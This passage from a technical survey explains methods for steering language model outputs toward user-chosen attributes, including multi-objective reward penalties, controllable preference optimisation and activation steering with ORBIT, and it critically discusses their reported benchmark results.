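where $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the vector of average rewards that the model's answers earn, $p$ is the vector of weights the user asked for, and $\phi$ is the gap they tolerate. The penalty compares what the model produced with what the user requested, which plain SteerLM training never does. In a toy task where an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, ordinary PPO on a weighted sum drifted toward one activity even when the weights were mixed, while the new method stayed close to the requested split. He and colleagues report that it also beats Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups on language tasks, and they fit the training of a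 7-billion-parameter model onto a single GPU.

**Controllable preference optimisation** is closer to SteerLM, because the user sets a level from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, began with attribute-conditioned SFT on Mistral 7B, using scores that GPT-4 had given for helpfulness and honesty. They followed it with a version of DPO in which the request decides which of two answers is better. Each answer gets the value

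$$R=\sum_i \omega_i g_i,\qquad g_i=\begin{cases}-\lambda_i\,|p_i-c_i| & \text{if the user set attribute } i,\\ p_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p_i$ is the answer's score on attribute $i$, $c_i$ is the requested score, and $\omega_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are weights.

Suppose one answer has 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and another has 3 and 4. If the user sets nothing and the two attributes count equally, the values are 4 and 3.5, so DPO trains the model to prefer the first answer. If the user asks for a helpfulness of 3 and $\lambda$ is 1, the values become 0.5 and 2, and DPO trains the model to prefer the second. Because the preferred answer changes with the request, training directly pushes the model to use the setting.

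Guo and colleagues compared their model with others trained on the same data, including models trained with PPO, DPO and Curry-DPO, a DPO variant that trains on the goals in separate rounds. They did not compare it with multi-objective RLHF. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 on three benchmarks, one for each goal.

| Model and setting | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
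| SFT | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| PPO | 6.65 | 8.14 | 2.96 | 5.92 |
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Conditioned SFT only, best setting for each test | 6.43 | 8.50 | 5.18 | 6.70 |
| Full method, helpfulness set to 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Full method, honesty set to 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Full method, harmlessness set to 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
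| Full method, best setting for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The headline average of 7.69 uses a different setting for each benchmark. With one setting throughout, the best average is 6.71, the same as Curry-DPO's. So the method lets someone choose which goal to favor for each prompt, but the goals still conflict, and the gain depends on choosing well. A developer could fix the setting for each application, but a general chatbot would need some way to pick one for every message.

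The side effects are also large. Setting harmlessness to 5 lowered the helpfulness score to 4.09, well below plain SFT. In an example from Guo and colleagues, adding a harmlessness setting to the other two leads the model to describe legal ways to manage money instead of explaining how to hide it from the police. But they do not report benchmark scores with all three attributes set at once.

Conditioned SFT alone, the SteerLM part, matched Curry-DPO and beat PPO on average, though it again had the advantage of a setting matched to each test. Adding ordinary DPO after that step made the model less harmful but also less responsive to the settings. Conditional DPO avoided that loss of responsiveness. Training a SteerLM model further with a standard preference method may therefore make it harder to steer.

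### Changing the model's internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's internal vectors at run time and leaves its weights and prompt unchanged. In the simplest version, to make answers more concise, for example, a developer runs the model on prompts that call for concise answers and on matching prompts that call for wordy ones, records the internal vectors, and subtracts the wordy average from the concise one. Adding the difference to the internal vectors makes later answers more concise. A new attribute needs only a new set of contrasting prompts, but the developer must be able to modify the running model, which a customer of a hosted model usually can't do.

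Steering several attributes at once is difficult because their directions interfere. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured a similarity of −0.45 between the directions for "concise" and "expert" at one layer of Llama 3.2 3B (−1 would mean exactly opposite), so adding both partly cancels each. Directions also differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer, so the longest dominates the sum.

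ORBIT, their method, rotates the internal vector where the simplest version adds to it. It collects the directions for all the chosen attributes into one shared subspace and splits the vector $h$ into a part inside that subspace, $h_{\text{in}}$, and the rest, $h_\perp$. For each attribute $k$ with direction $b_k$, it computes how far the vector points the wrong way, $g_k=\max(0,-h\cdot b_k)$, and then sets

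$$h'=\|h_{\text{in}}\|\,\frac{\sum_k g_k b_k}{\left\|\sum_k g_k b_k\right\|}+h_\perp.$$

An attribute that the text already expresses has $g_k=0$ and adds nothing to the target direction. If every $g_k$ is 0, ORBIT leaves the vector unchanged. Because the rotation preserves the vector's length, ORBIT can act at every layer without making the vector so long that the text becomes incoherent.

Ghasemi and colleagues tried to control three HelpSteer attributes at once in Llama 3 8B Instruct, raising helpfulness and coherence while lowering verbosity. They compared ORBIT with MSRS and MAT-STEER, which learn from labelled examples how to combine attributes. GPT-4o scored the answers to 500 prompts from 0 to 4, using the written descriptions that NVIDIA had given its raters.

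| Method | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Coherence (higher is better) | Verbosity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

ORBIT was the only method that did not make anything worse, and the only one that did not use NVIDIA's ratings. It took its directions from contrasting prompts instead. MSRS and MAT-STEER both learned from the ratings, and MAT-STEER made answers longer when the goal was to shorten them. That is a poor result for the ratings as steering data, though both methods used settings from their original papers, which might not suit this test.

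The improvement is small. Verbosity fell by 0.2 points, while neighbouring SteerLM settings are a full point apart, and helpfulness did not change. Ghasemi and colleagues left out an optional push that strengthens ORBIT, so a larger effect may be possible. In their tests on personality traits with Qwen 2.5 7B, doubling that push from its tuned value raised the trait score from 3.51 to 4.12 out of 10 but lowered coherence from 82 to 57 out of 100.

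ORBIT controls two attributes much better when they normally go together. Making Llama 3.2 3B more casual and less expert, a natural combination, moved the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 and the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41, with some loss of coherence. Making it both more concise and more expert, as the doctor who wants an expert answer in two lines would ask, moved the concise score only from 5.75 to 6.38 and the expert score from 7.50 to 7.69. Simpler ways of combining the two directions did worse. Steering thus has the same difficulty with unusual combinations that a SteerLM model probably has, although it uses no training answers in which the attributes are correlated.

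There is little evidence on whether activation steering works better than prompting. *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible? (2024)* reports that its method, AlignEZ, controlled helpfulness, harmlessness and humour better than prompting did, both for a base model and for one trained with RLHF. Castillo and colleagues found that prompting worked better for the concepts they tested. Adding a direction to Qwen's activations gave a concept score of 0.97 at best, with fluency down to 0.40, whereas an instruction gave 1.19 with fluency at 1.57. The HelpSteer test did not include a prompting baseline, so it is unknown whether telling Llama to be brief would have cut verbosity by more than ORBIT's 0.2 points.
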